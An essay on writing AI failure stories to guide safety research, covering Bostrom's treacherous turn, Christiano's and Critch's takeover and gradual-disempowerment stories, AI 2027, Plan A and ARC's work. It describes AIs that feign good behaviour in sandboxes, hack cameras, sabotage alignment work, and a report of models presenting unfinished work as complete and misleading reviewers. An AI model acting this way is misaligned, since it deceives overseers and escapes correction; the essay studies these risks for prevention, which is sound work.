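# Writing many AI failure stories to find interventions that work across them

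## What a failure story is and how it points to research

A failure story describes a concrete sequence of events in which developing artificial intelligence (AI) leads to catastrophe. The catastrophe is usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The usual cause is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, write these stories to find problems worth working on.

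Many prominent people have warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that these warnings are mostly vague and that few writers trace a path from present systems to the disaster. A story that traces such a path gives researchers specific parts to work on one at a time, which a vague warning does not.

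A failure story has starting conditions, actors, steps and an outcome. The starting conditions are the technology and the society in which events begin. The actors may be companies, governments, individual people or AI systems. A step is an event or condition without which the story, as told, would not reach catastrophe. The outcome is the catastrophe. An intervention is research, a technical measure or a policy meant to stop a step from happening. Stopping a step ends only that story, and events may still reach the same outcome in another way.

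### Stories, forecasts and lists of hazards

A failure story has to be possible but, unlike a forecast, doesn't have to be likely, and its writer often says so. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." He introduced a later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), by warning that it was not what he expected. It has a harder technical problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he thought probable, and he put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. Some stories are also forecasts, such as the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues call their "best guess".

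A good list of hazards makes it harder to forget a category, but it doesn't show which event has to come before which, so it doesn't show where an interruption would help. Chin's paper contains both a classification of risks and a set of pathways that put events in order. The classification sorts six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether one AI system or several take part. Chin recommends it for finding measures that suit a whole class of risks, such as checking who a company's customers are to address intentional harm. The pathways start from a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and follow it through an event to a consequence. For example, a model with the knowledge to help build a biological weapon is a hazard, the release of the weapon is the event, and mass injury and death are the consequence. Chin recommends the pathways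 for finding measures that suit one scenario.

### Four stories from 2014 to 2021

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described how a single AI system might take over. In his story, automation has been useful for years. Driverless trucks occasionally crash and military drones sometimes kill civilians, but smarter systems have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a "seed AI", a system able to improve itself, and tests it in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world. It behaves well, and even better as it becomes more intelligent, so the researchers let it out. But it had behaved well because this served its aims while it was weak. Once it is strong enough, it pursues those aims directly, and nobody can stop it.

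Bostrom named this the treacherous turn. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* (2014) summarizes his book's takeover scenario in four phases. Researchers build the seed AI, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, it prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and it then openly carries out its plan, perhaps killing everyone at the outset to remove opposition. This is awkward for anyone who tests AI systems, because a safe system and a dangerous one can produce the same reassuring results.

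Christiano thought failure would probably look different. The first part of his 2019 post describes a slow decline in which society gets better at hitting measurable targets and loses sight of what the targets were for. The second part is more violent. Machine learning searches through a huge number of policies (rules for what to do in each situation) and keeps the ones that score well in training. A policy that seeks influence will also score well, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such policies. If it does produce them, the resulting systems spend years being useful and looking harmless. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a cascade of automation failures from which society cannot recover, and the systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. Kokotajlo pointed out in the comments that this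 follows Bostrom's sequence fairly closely.

Readers still misjudged how it ended. Carl Shulman, another commenter, complained that the wording suggested a takeover without robot armies, and that a Vox article reflected that impression. Christiano agreed that he had failed to make the ending clear. When a writer focuses on the turning point and describes the outcome only vaguely, readers can imagine a milder outcome than the writer intended.

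In two more stories, both published in 2021, many systems and firms drift out of human control together. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a "Production Web". Companies adopt software that manages staff and recommends business decisions, and companies that hold back fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and utilities trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. Their goods are so cheap that courts, which judge monopolies by consumer welfare, find no harm. By the time people realize that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them. Farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen run out.

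Critch told this story three ways, all with the same ending. In one version managers lose their jobs before engineers, in another engineers go first, and in a third banks automate themselves, whereas in the original firms abandon them for digital currencies. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same end whichever actor carries out which part. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, where the rest keep going if one walker is distracted. Comparing the versions also helps separate the steps the ending depends on from incidental details. The replaced workers' generous retirement packages are a detail, because the story would go ahead without them. Competitive pressure is a step, because without it firms that kept human managers would survive. One kind of intervention on the Production Web is to make each AI system care about human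 survival, and another is to reduce the competitive pressure. Critch considered both valuable and probably necessary.

In Christiano's 2021 story, posted in response to Critch's, people respond more competently. Automated factories and armies become too complicated to inspect, so people judge them by results. Early on, a financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors. In a war game, drones surrender a city and corrupt its communications so that everything looks fine. People fix each of these problems with more cameras, more audits and heavier penalties, and the fixes work. But machines eventually build the cameras and run the audits, and the whole apparatus is aimed at ensuring that no report of trouble ever arrives. In the end, the systems do this by seizing the sensors and permanently replacing the data with good news. The humans are dead or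 powerless. Unlike the system in Bostrom's story, none of these systems needs a secret aim.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) develops the slow stories more fully. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through present trends and incentives, without a sudden leap in capability or an openly hostile AI.

### From steps to research questions

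The slow failure in *What failure looks like* depends on a difference between two tasks. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. It can't learn to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants in the same way, because trial and error gives no usable signal for that task. Christiano wrote the story as continuous prose, but it divides fairly naturally into five steps, though another reader might divide it differently.

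| Step in the story | Research question |
|---|---|
| Machine learning improves much faster at goals that people can measure quickly than at goals they cannot. | How can developers train a system to help someone reach a true belief, when no quick measurement tracks success? |
| Companies, police forces and legislatures steer these systems by proxies (measurable stand-ins) such as profit or reported crime, and the proxies come apart from their purpose. | Which proxies break first under heavy optimisation, and what would reveal the break early? |
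| Repairing the proxies becomes too complex for human reasoning, so people automate the repairs too, again with a measurable target. | Can people with AI assistants reliably check work that they could not judge alone? |
| Agreement that something has gone wrong comes too late or never, because people are getting richer and experts honestly disagree. | What evidence, from sources outside the systems under suspicion, would settle the disagreement in time? |
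| States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily, and the rest carry on. | What agreements, and what means of checking compliance, would let states slow down together? |

In the end, people lose any real ability to influence where society is going. The questions require quite different skills. Machine-learning researchers could start on the training question right away, while the question about states needs diplomats and verification specialists.

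There is already some evidence on whether AI assistants can check AI work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt described using two Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for large tasks that are hard to check. The models often left work unfinished and presented it as complete. Separate copies acting as reviewers judged the work reasonably well in simple cases, but in harder cases the write-ups sometimes misled them, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them exactly which kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less. This is one researcher's experience at the edge of what those models could do, and he thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be much reduced within a year on comparable tasks. He expected it to persist where human experts disagree about what good work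 is, and Christiano's story depends on it persisting in roughly those cases.

Splitting a story also gives critics specific claims to dispute. Shulman doubted that the repairs would fail in the way described. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it at once to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage, so a long period between success and disaster seemed unstable to him. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a sociologist's objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In both, he argues, feedback loops only ever make matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas new technologies have historically provoked conflict and organised resistance. The objection applies less to Christiano's story, which includes popular movements for reform and governments that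 slow AI sharply, though it explains their failure in only two sentences. Someone who takes Jedlička's objection seriously would therefore study the last two rows of the table first.

A story can also direct research more narrowly, by ruling out a proposed method. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes alternating between thinking of an algorithm that might keep an AI system aligned and thinking of a plausible story in which the algorithm fails. One algorithm has an AI predict what cameras would show if it followed a given plan, and has people rate the predicted videos. In the failure story for this algorithm, the AI finds a plan that quietly gathers resources and hacks the cameras, because faked footage can look better than any real future. That story is enough for him to look for something else, such as extra AI assistants that point out what the human raters missed.

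For this purpose, a story can be improbable as long as it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world. He finds contradictions by adding detail. One of his stories required an AI to simulate the world atom by atom, including the computer running the simulation, which is impossible. He dropped that story, then found that the same difficulty came back with a coarser simulation. He guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which no plausible failure story remains.

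### One story or many

All of this can be done with a single story, but a single story may be a poor guide to the whole danger. A risk is conjunctive if it requires several conditions to hold together, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions or routes is enough. Each story alone is conjunctive because all its steps must happen. People disagree about whether AI catastrophe as a whole is better described as conjunctive or disjunctive, and the probability is calculated quite differently in each case.

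In the top-rated comment on Christiano's 2019 post, Wei Dai said he thought the risk could arise in so many separate ways that no one story, however broad, could clearly account for most of it. He added other stories. In one, AI-driven persuasion leaves everybody effectively insane. In another, groups of people settle space with the help of their AIs and build utopias that are in fact terrible. Christiano replied that some of these would worsen the failure he had described, and that the rest were separate problems he wasn't trying to describe. Both positions are reasonable, and they lead to different ways of working.

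A group can adopt a canonical story, the failure story it treats as its main picture of the risk, and refine it until the weak points show. Or it can assemble a story set, a collection of deliberately different failure stories, and look for steps that recur. Greenblatt's post ends with material for a small story set. In "Slopolis", capable AIs produce poor work that looks good. In "Hackistan", AIs cheat blatantly, and people can detect the cheating but can't get rid of it. In "Schemeria", AIs plot against their developers and get caught, while in "Lurkville" they plot without getting caught. In "Easyland", things are fine. These are conditions more than sequences of events, so someone would still have to write the stories. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt expected something like Hackistan, but by April 2026 thought Slopolis more likely. If a group had spent that year developing a Hackistan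 story, it would have had to ask how much of its work still applied. Dividing the year among all five would have left it knowing each of them less well.

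## The case for working one story out in detail

The argument for spending the whole year on one story is that mistakes in a plan tend to stay hidden until someone has to write down what happens, in what order, and why everyone involved goes along with it. Someone who writes five sketches instead can skip the hard parts of each one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation that Kokotajlo directs, acts on this argument by writing out policies and predictions year by year. Christiano does something similar with proposed training algorithms.

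### What happens next?

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* named the group's method for testing a policy. Someone who favours the policy tries to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. Equilibrium here means that every actor has already done whatever serves it best, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If a government in the story passes up an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why or change the story. The group thinks that many proposals for handling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about as wide a range of tasks as a person, fail this test. It describes six kinds of weakness that the exercise can expose.

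Some proposals turn out to have almost no content. A call for the democratic, multinational development of AGI sounds good, but its author may have nothing in mind beyond approval of democracy. The group calls such phrases applause lights. Writing the scenario gives the author a chance to notice what is missing and add it.

Other proposals, such as retraining programmes, rest on a bad analogy between AGI and earlier waves of automation, after which displaced workers found new kinds of jobs. Unlike earlier machines, AGI can also do the work that people move into. Suppose AI takes over all office work, and the office workers move into manual jobs or jobs where customers want a human being. Then the automated researchers solve robotics, and the manual jobs go too.

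A goal such as beating China to AGI is incomplete because it doesn't specify what to do after winning. The essayist Gwern, whom the group quotes, asks what the winner would do next. With a year's lead, the United States could sabotage Chinese AI programmes, lobby the United Nations to approve air strikes, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth until Chinese AGI arrives.

Optimistic assumptions are hard to spot, especially the assumption that people will ignore their own incentives. Someone drafting an international agreement can easily forget that countries that were racing the day before will probably look for ways out of it. A written scenario makes it easy for others to ask awkward questions, such as what happens if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator.

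A policy can also be sound and miss the main problem. The group's example is legal liability for AI developers in the world of *AI 2027*. The leading American company has a system that speeds up its research fiftyfold, but doesn't know whether the system is aligned. Its Chinese rival is two months behind. If the company carries on, it may lose control of the system, and if it stops, it loses the lead. A liability law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it would barely affect this decision. The group accepts that a defender of liability could be concerned with a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI, or could be offering a modest improvement to a larger package. In that case the defender should describe a future in which the improvement matters, and then ask how much that future differs from the one they would normally expect.

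The remaining weakness is inconsistency. While writing its next scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that outperformed the best human programmers. A robust agreement would be much harder without technology to check that the other side was complying, and much of that technology did not exist. So the group revised the earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop it, and changed its recommendations for the present.

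The verification case is better evidence for the method than the other examples. The group says those are simplified, and it chose the proposals that fail in them. In the verification case, the writers discovered that they had put steps in the wrong order. Anyone listing the requirements for a treaty might have included verification, but placing the treaty at a particular point in a story showed that work on verification had to begin years before anyone would sign.

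One reader objected to the equilibrium test, arguing that tariffs and export controls under President Trump have followed ego and whim more than national interest, so a story in which states act rationally will mislead. The group had partly allowed for this. It says actors can fail to serve their own interests through ignorance or poor coordination, but the writer should then state the reason. That seems a fair answer for a single blunder. It helps less with a government that is generally erratic, because the writer can always supply a reason for whatever move the writer wants.

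### AI 2027 and the ending nobody could write

The group already worked this way before it named the method. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from mid-2025, as AI does a growing share of its research. In early 2027 China steals one of the company's models, which tightens the race. Over that year the AIs take over all the research and improve themselves faster and faster. Then the company notices signs that the AIs are sabotaging alignment work. Somebody leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

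The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and the AIs build successors that share their aims. They spread through government and business, direct the building of a robot economy that can run without people, and release a biological weapon in 2030 that kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which happens to work.

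AI 2027 was written one period at a time, from start to finish, with no particular outcome in mind. The writers then threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each participant plays a government, a company or some other actor and pursues that actor's goals.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained how they chose the story's events. They wrote what they thought most likely on the largest questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved. They could not hope to get the details right. For example, they had to give the AIs a specific final goal, and Lifland recalled thinking the one they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

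Writing the most likely event at every point would also have been a mistake. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, an ordinary month is always the better guess. Yet the chance of at least one extraordinary event over three years is about two in three, so a story made entirely of best guesses is too uneventful. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably still had too few strange events.

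The authors may have learned their most useful lesson from an ending they failed to write. They tried for some time to write a good outcome that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but every version needed governments to behave in ways they couldn't believe. The hopeful ending they published therefore depends on luck, and Lifland said so. Describing governments that would slow down for long enough to solve alignment was much harder than recommending that they do it. Such a failure depends partly on the writers' imagination, and a different team might have found a way.

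### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario for which it had needed the verification programme. It is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, until 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed writing to both scenarios, explains the rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario assumes that the American government makes only good choices, but everyone else has to behave believably, which includes thwarting America whenever they have reason to. Assuming good American choices gives the group what it could not find for *AI 2027*, and lets it work out what a willing government would have to do.

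Without the agreement, superintelligence in this story would arrive in 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, that the authors are unsure about timing and want different scenarios to assume different dates. They had already used 2027, and 2030 was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence sooner.

Many features of Plan A answer the question of what happens next. The two governments don't trust each other, so each will try to cheat. The plan therefore puts new chips under joint control, tracks down the old ones, and moves nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. According to Alexander, its authors estimate that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, which is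 one reason they don't plan a much longer delay.

Then the agreement might collapse. The world would by then have far more computing power than when the countries signed, so a new race would be faster than the one they had stopped. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times the computing power makes AI research three times as fast, and a hundred times makes it ten times as fast. With a hundred times the computing power, a last stretch to superintelligence that would have taken a year would take about five weeks. So the plan has both governments hold switches that can destroy the new data centres. In case somebody sabotages the switches, the United States builds its centres in Mongolia and China builds its centres in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. If the other side tried, the owners would wreck their own machines to keep them out of enemy hands. Kokotajlo calls this geographical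 backup "very dumb", which is an advantage because it doesn't rely on delicate technology.

The authors do not present this plan as safe. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their account of Kokotajlo's interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, report that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen.

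In the story, almost nothing important happens in American law until the deal with China. Within weeks of publication, Kokotajlo had changed his mind about this. He told Lawfare that serious domestic regulation would probably come first and would make the deal easier to reach. The dated, year-by-year format makes this kind of omission easy to see, but the team still published the scenario with it after spending most of a year on the work and looking for exactly this sort of problem.

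Readers could also apply the method to the plan itself. One wrote a scene about enforcing the proposal to slow the discovery of better algorithms. An Indian company publishes a paper about making its AI more pleasant to use. Some academics suspect that the model has also become cleverer, though the standard tests don't show it. They email the American regulator, whose inbox is already full of complaints about a biased European model, an overly persuasive Brazilian one, and a data centre that is harming fish. The scene is only a few sentences long, but it makes a strong case that the rule would be very hard to enforce. Other readers questioned whether publishing all AI research is compatible with keeping dangerous methods secure.

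Plan A's companion scenarios are shorter and less developed. They include Plan S, for shutting AI development down, and Plan B, in which the United States slows its own companies a little and actively holds China back. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Kokotajlo said he had written these in less detail and let them trail off without a definite outcome. He also said Plan S might be better than Plan A. If so, the group has put most of its scrutiny into a plan it isn't sure is the best one, and a reader comparing the two can see most of Plan A's problems but not those of Plan S.

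### Christiano's three examples

Christiano does something similar with a narrower target, alternating between designing training algorithms and writing stories about how they could fail. He looks for ways an algorithm could produce a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. An algorithm also fails if it is safe but uncompetitive, because developers would use something else. He works with the worst plausible case partly because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. This approach also means he doesn't have to predict what kind of AI will arrive, or when.

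In his three examples, he proposes each new algorithm in response to the failure story that ruled out the previous one. He begins with the AI that hacks its cameras to earn good ratings for its plans. To test whether that story is plausible, he makes it more specific. The AI might be designing a computing cluster. It could change some configuration files in a way that leaves a security hole nobody understands, then send a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker, who corrupts the figures people use to judge the cluster. The story remains plausible with the added detail, so he looks for another algorithm.

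The next strategy is to give the raters AI assistants, using methods including iterated amplification and AI debate. In the failure story, the AI learns how the world works by searching a huge number of possible physical models and keeping one that fits its videos. That model also predicts things no camera sees, such as what code a distant computer is running. These predictions are valuable, and nothing else can supply them. But the search was far more complex than anything the trained assistants can do, and nobody can break it into pieces small enough to hand to them. The assistants therefore can't check what the model implies about the unseen computer. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind their competitors, but if they use it, the AI may choose a plan in which that computer hacks the cameras.

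So Christiano tries to change which models the search can find. In imitative generalization, the search covers only models that a person can understand, perhaps with help. It looks for one that seems plausible to the person and lets them predict the videos. The person could then use the model to work out whether somebody has hacked the cameras. This fails in a story where the AI describes the world entirely in terms of atoms and can easily read the video data off its simulation. The search scores a model higher for explaining the data and lower for each additional assumption. A statement connecting the atoms to something people care about, such as whether a camera is working, is an additional assumption, and it doesn't improve the predictions because the atoms already account for every pixel. The search therefore favours a model without that statement, which leaves the person unable to tell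 what is going on.

The original story proved impossible because the simulation would have to include the AI's own computer, but a coarser version avoids that problem. The AI could use a description that is still more detailed than human concepts, or one that is alien to them, and the connection between the description and those concepts would again be missing. Adding detail to a story can therefore rule out a failure as well as confirm one, and when it rules one out, Christiano has to check whether a repaired version of the story brings the problem back.

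He moves between a collection of possible algorithms and a collection of possible failure stories, rather than devoting himself to one story. If he can't break an algorithm, he tries to break the whole family it belongs to, or makes the algorithm more precise until a weakness shows. If every algorithm looks doomed, he checks the stories for contradictions. If he finds none, he tries to combine the stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he would also count as a success. Like the AI Futures Project, he believes a story has to become specific before anyone can trust what it seems to show.

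### What became of the programme

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to pursue this kind of work, and its research has since become much more mathematical. In a personal account that ARC published, one of its researchers describes the current aim as analysing a model's internal workings to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

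The obvious alternative, testing the model on many inputs and counting the failures, assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones, and a deceptive system would make sure they didn't. ARC's estimators are supposed to avoid this assumption. The researcher illustrates this by asking whether, among the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion), those with an even number of prime factors outnumber those with an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 in the first group and 480 in the second. Ordinary sampling projects that 4% surplus onto the whole billion. The kind of estimator ARC wants starts by presuming that the two groups balance, then counts only the surplus of 40 it has found. If the presumption is wrong, ARC hopes there will be a structural reason that someone can give the estimator as advice.

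ARC has a method of this kind for simple neural networks. It estimates a network's average output more efficiently than sampling does, when performance is averaged over networks with random settings. But trained networks are full of structure that random ones lack, and ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate. The researcher says continued failure to produce good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

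Worst-case stories still shape ARC's work. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that inspecting it reveals nothing beyond what it does. If a neural network could end up scrambled in that way, examining the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

The hacked cameras in the first of Christiano's three stories also remain an unsolved problem for ARC, the organisation he founded to find an answer. ARC has an idea for detecting when an outcome looks good for the wrong reason, such as tampered footage. But the researcher can't say how it would work, doubts that anyone else at ARC can, and reports that work on it is mostly on hold. The story did make it possible to rule out a tempting approach with almost no effort, and it has kept a clear requirement in view for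 years, though that requirement has proved far harder to meet than to state.

### What one story can settle

Christiano wants an algorithm that works in every plausible situation, so one plausible situation in which it fails is enough to show that he doesn't have it. If he looks for one and finds none, he learns much less, since he may have missed it. He says that even success would not give him a proof of safety. He would have some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to break the algorithm, and experiments could still turn up a problem.

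Even the refutation is less firm than it would be in mathematics. A computer scientist can show that an algorithm is slow by specifying exactly a network of points and lines on which it runs slowly, and anybody can check the result. Nobody can specify a story about the world completely, so its plausibility is a matter of judgement, and two careful people may disagree about whether it has refuted anything.

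Scenario scrutiny instead requires a single plausible story in which the policy succeeds. The AI Futures Project treats failure to write one as a serious warning, but doesn't treat success in writing one as a reason to adopt the policy. It compares the requirement to asking a construction company for a blueprint and a cost estimate. These aren't enough to win the contract, but they make it easier to reject companies that have no idea how to construct the building.

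A failure story is a weaker reason to reject a policy than to reject one of Christiano's algorithms, because every policy fails in some plausible world. Kokotajlo estimates that Plan A fails in about 15% of them, and he still recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Choosing between policies requires knowing how likely the different stories are, and adding detail to one story doesn't provide that. Detail can still show that a policy lacks something it needs, as with verification, and the policy's supporters can then add it.

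They also have to be willing to listen. Kokotajlo told Lawfare about the Japanese navy's preparations for the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one war game, the officer playing the Americans placed a fleet to the north and destroyed the Japanese force. The planners set the result aside because the Americans weren't supposed to know that the attack was coming. The Americans did know, and they won the battle. Kokotajlo uses this example to argue for war games, in which somebody has the job of breaking the plan, and he would like officials to use them for superintelligence. But the example also shows that planners can have the right story and still ignore it.

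### The price of detail

The AI Futures Project concedes that scenarios have several drawbacks. A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, which matters to a busy official. It also doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of, or which details the outcome depends on. Nobody can naturally write that the United States nationalizes AGI "with 38% probability", so in the story it either happens or doesn't. Lifland told AXRP, for example, that people focused on the year in the title of *AI 2027* more than the authors had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the authors' median. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians were later.

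Writing a scenario can also mislead the writer, who may feel more certain while still being confused about the parts they glossed over. Psychologists have found that people judge easily imagined events to be more likely. The group replies that abstract arguments leave even more confusion, and that outside reviewers can find some of the confusion that remains in a scenario.

The group thinks anchoring on one path is perhaps the biggest risk. Lifland gave an example, though he didn't describe it as one. Moving the key events of *AI 2027* to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so the authors made few changes of that kind. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 before they published, and he knew his opinion had changed, but the story kept its original dates because it was too detailed to move.

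The group's answer is to favour policies that would also work in other plausible worlds, and to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and turning points. So far it has produced two large ones, 15 months apart, along with the short companions to Plan A. When it announced the second, the AI Futures Project said it might start another, but that "these megaprojects take so much time". It had hoped other people would help, and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed with the entries. Kokotajlo has since welcomed the scenario *Europe 2031*, which he thinks *AI 2027* inspired. At this rate, writing many different scenarios will take a very long time, mainly because of the detail that makes each one useful.

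Readers quickly found a gap in both scenarios, which assume that AI will reach superintelligence within a few years unless governments intervene. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that if the world is only heading for some clever inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan doesn't matter much either way. Several commenters thought it would matter. One argued that slowing AI would then postpone the inventions for nothing, while falling birth rates and weak productivity continued. Another wanted the plan to cover what should change if progress slowed, but admitted that this was asking for even more work. A third said they would support international restrictions once AI was adding more than 10% a year to the economy, had pushed unemployment above 20%, or had posed a security threat far beyond anything yet seen. Plan A has no such thresholds for a stall, though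 Alexander says its authors would recommend a slower or faster pace if circumstances called for it.

A stall is a real possibility by the authors' own estimates. In his interview with AXRP, Lifland put his 75th percentile for an AI that fully automates programming in the late 2030s, perhaps 2040. He added that recent progress might bring his dates forward, and by August 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI had returned from 2030 to about 2028. Still, Lifland gave about a one-in-four chance that AI would be unable to do all of a programmer's work by the late 2030s. Without intervention, both scenarios would already have had superintelligence by then. Lifland thinks slower futures are less urgent because people will have time to deal with them later. That is a good reason to write the fast stories first, but a weaker one for adopting a policy before anyone has written the slow ones, since controls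 on chips and research would be in force in those futures too.

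## The case for writing many different stories

A group that has written only fast stories can't easily tell how its plan would work in a slow one. It has the same problem with any other assumption in its canonical story, such as how many AI systems there are or whether any human intends the harm. If nobody knows which route to catastrophe is most likely, a group that plans for only one may spend years preparing for something that never happens.

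Work to prevent one failure story could also make a different one more likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma. A misaligned AGI may take power from humanity, but an aligned one does what some particular people want, which gives them more power than anyone has ever held, and plausibly nobody deserves that much trust. A group that had written only the takeover story would see no downside to progress on alignment. If it had also written a misuse story, it would at least have to ask who controls the aligned system.

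### What the familiar story leaves out

Most early discussion of AI risk assumed a scenario like Bostrom's, in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes its creators' control and takes over the world. Kaj Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) sets out alternatives. In a summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala accepts that Bostrom's scenario could happen. But he thinks people who focus on it will overlook other routes to catastrophe, and that critics can fairly object that it requires many specific details to be true at once. He therefore breaks the scenario into steps and asks what else could have the same effect at each step.

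An AI may not need to be superintelligent to do serious damage. It needs only what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. How good it has to be at these depends on the defences it meets. Even a human official of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear arsenal. People who watch only for superintelligence might therefore miss a narrower system that is already dangerous.

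An AI may not need to escape confinement. Its developers might release it because competitors are releasing theirs, because they believe it is safe, because they think confinement is wrong, or because they are close to death and have nothing to lose. Criminals might also release one. An AI could even run a company while formally confined, if its advice had never been wrong and no manager wanted to risk losing their job by ignoring it.

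An AI also doesn't have to wait until it can win. In Bostrom's story, the AI waits because nothing threatens to overtake it. If there are several AIs, one that waits may lose its chance to another, so it might attack early despite poor odds. The attack could fail and still kill millions. Sotala therefore lowers the threshold from complete world domination to a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. The turmoil after such a catastrophe could leave institutions less able to stop the next AI project that got out of control.

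Picking one answer to each of these questions produces a story, and Sotala gives four examples. In one, many weak AIs each reason that a stronger rival may soon exist, so they all rebel at once and do terrible damage before people contain them. In another, Google makes increasingly questionable decisions on the advice of a strategic AI, and code the AI wrote quietly sabotages other people's AI projects until Google dominates the world. Better confinement might help with the weak AIs, but it would do nothing about Google's adviser, which does its damage without escaping.

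In comments on Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai worried that a vivid story about one risk would lead people to see it as the main or only thing to worry about, unless the writer kept insisting that it was one among many. Christiano kept to one picture because he wanted to show failure in a world that carries on more or less as usual, so that people could separate doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about aggravating factors such as war or a sudden leap in AI ability. That makes sense for persuading a sceptic, but it doesn't address Dai's worry that readers, once persuaded, will neglect other risks.

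### What researchers thought likely

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category.

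One of the five, labelled "Superintelligence", was a single hostile system that quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Two more were the violent and slow halves of Christiano's post. The remaining two were a war between humans that would not have ended in catastrophe without AI, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

The median probability for each of the five named scenarios fell between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other scenarios" was 20%, and most of those that respondents described had no public write-up. By these figures, work that could stop only one of the named scenarios would address about an eighth of the danger at best.

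Hardly anyone gave the even spread that the medians suggest. Nearly two-thirds of respondents (64%) gave three or more of the scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and each scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or higher. Only half the answers for "Superintelligence" lay between 5% and 20%. Clarke and colleagues also calculated the average distance between answers and the mean, which ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points. It would have been about 28 points if respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option, so the field was divided, but less sharply than that.

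Respondents had little confidence in the probabilities they gave, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). This weakens the case for studying one scenario in depth, even for a researcher who puts 70% on it.

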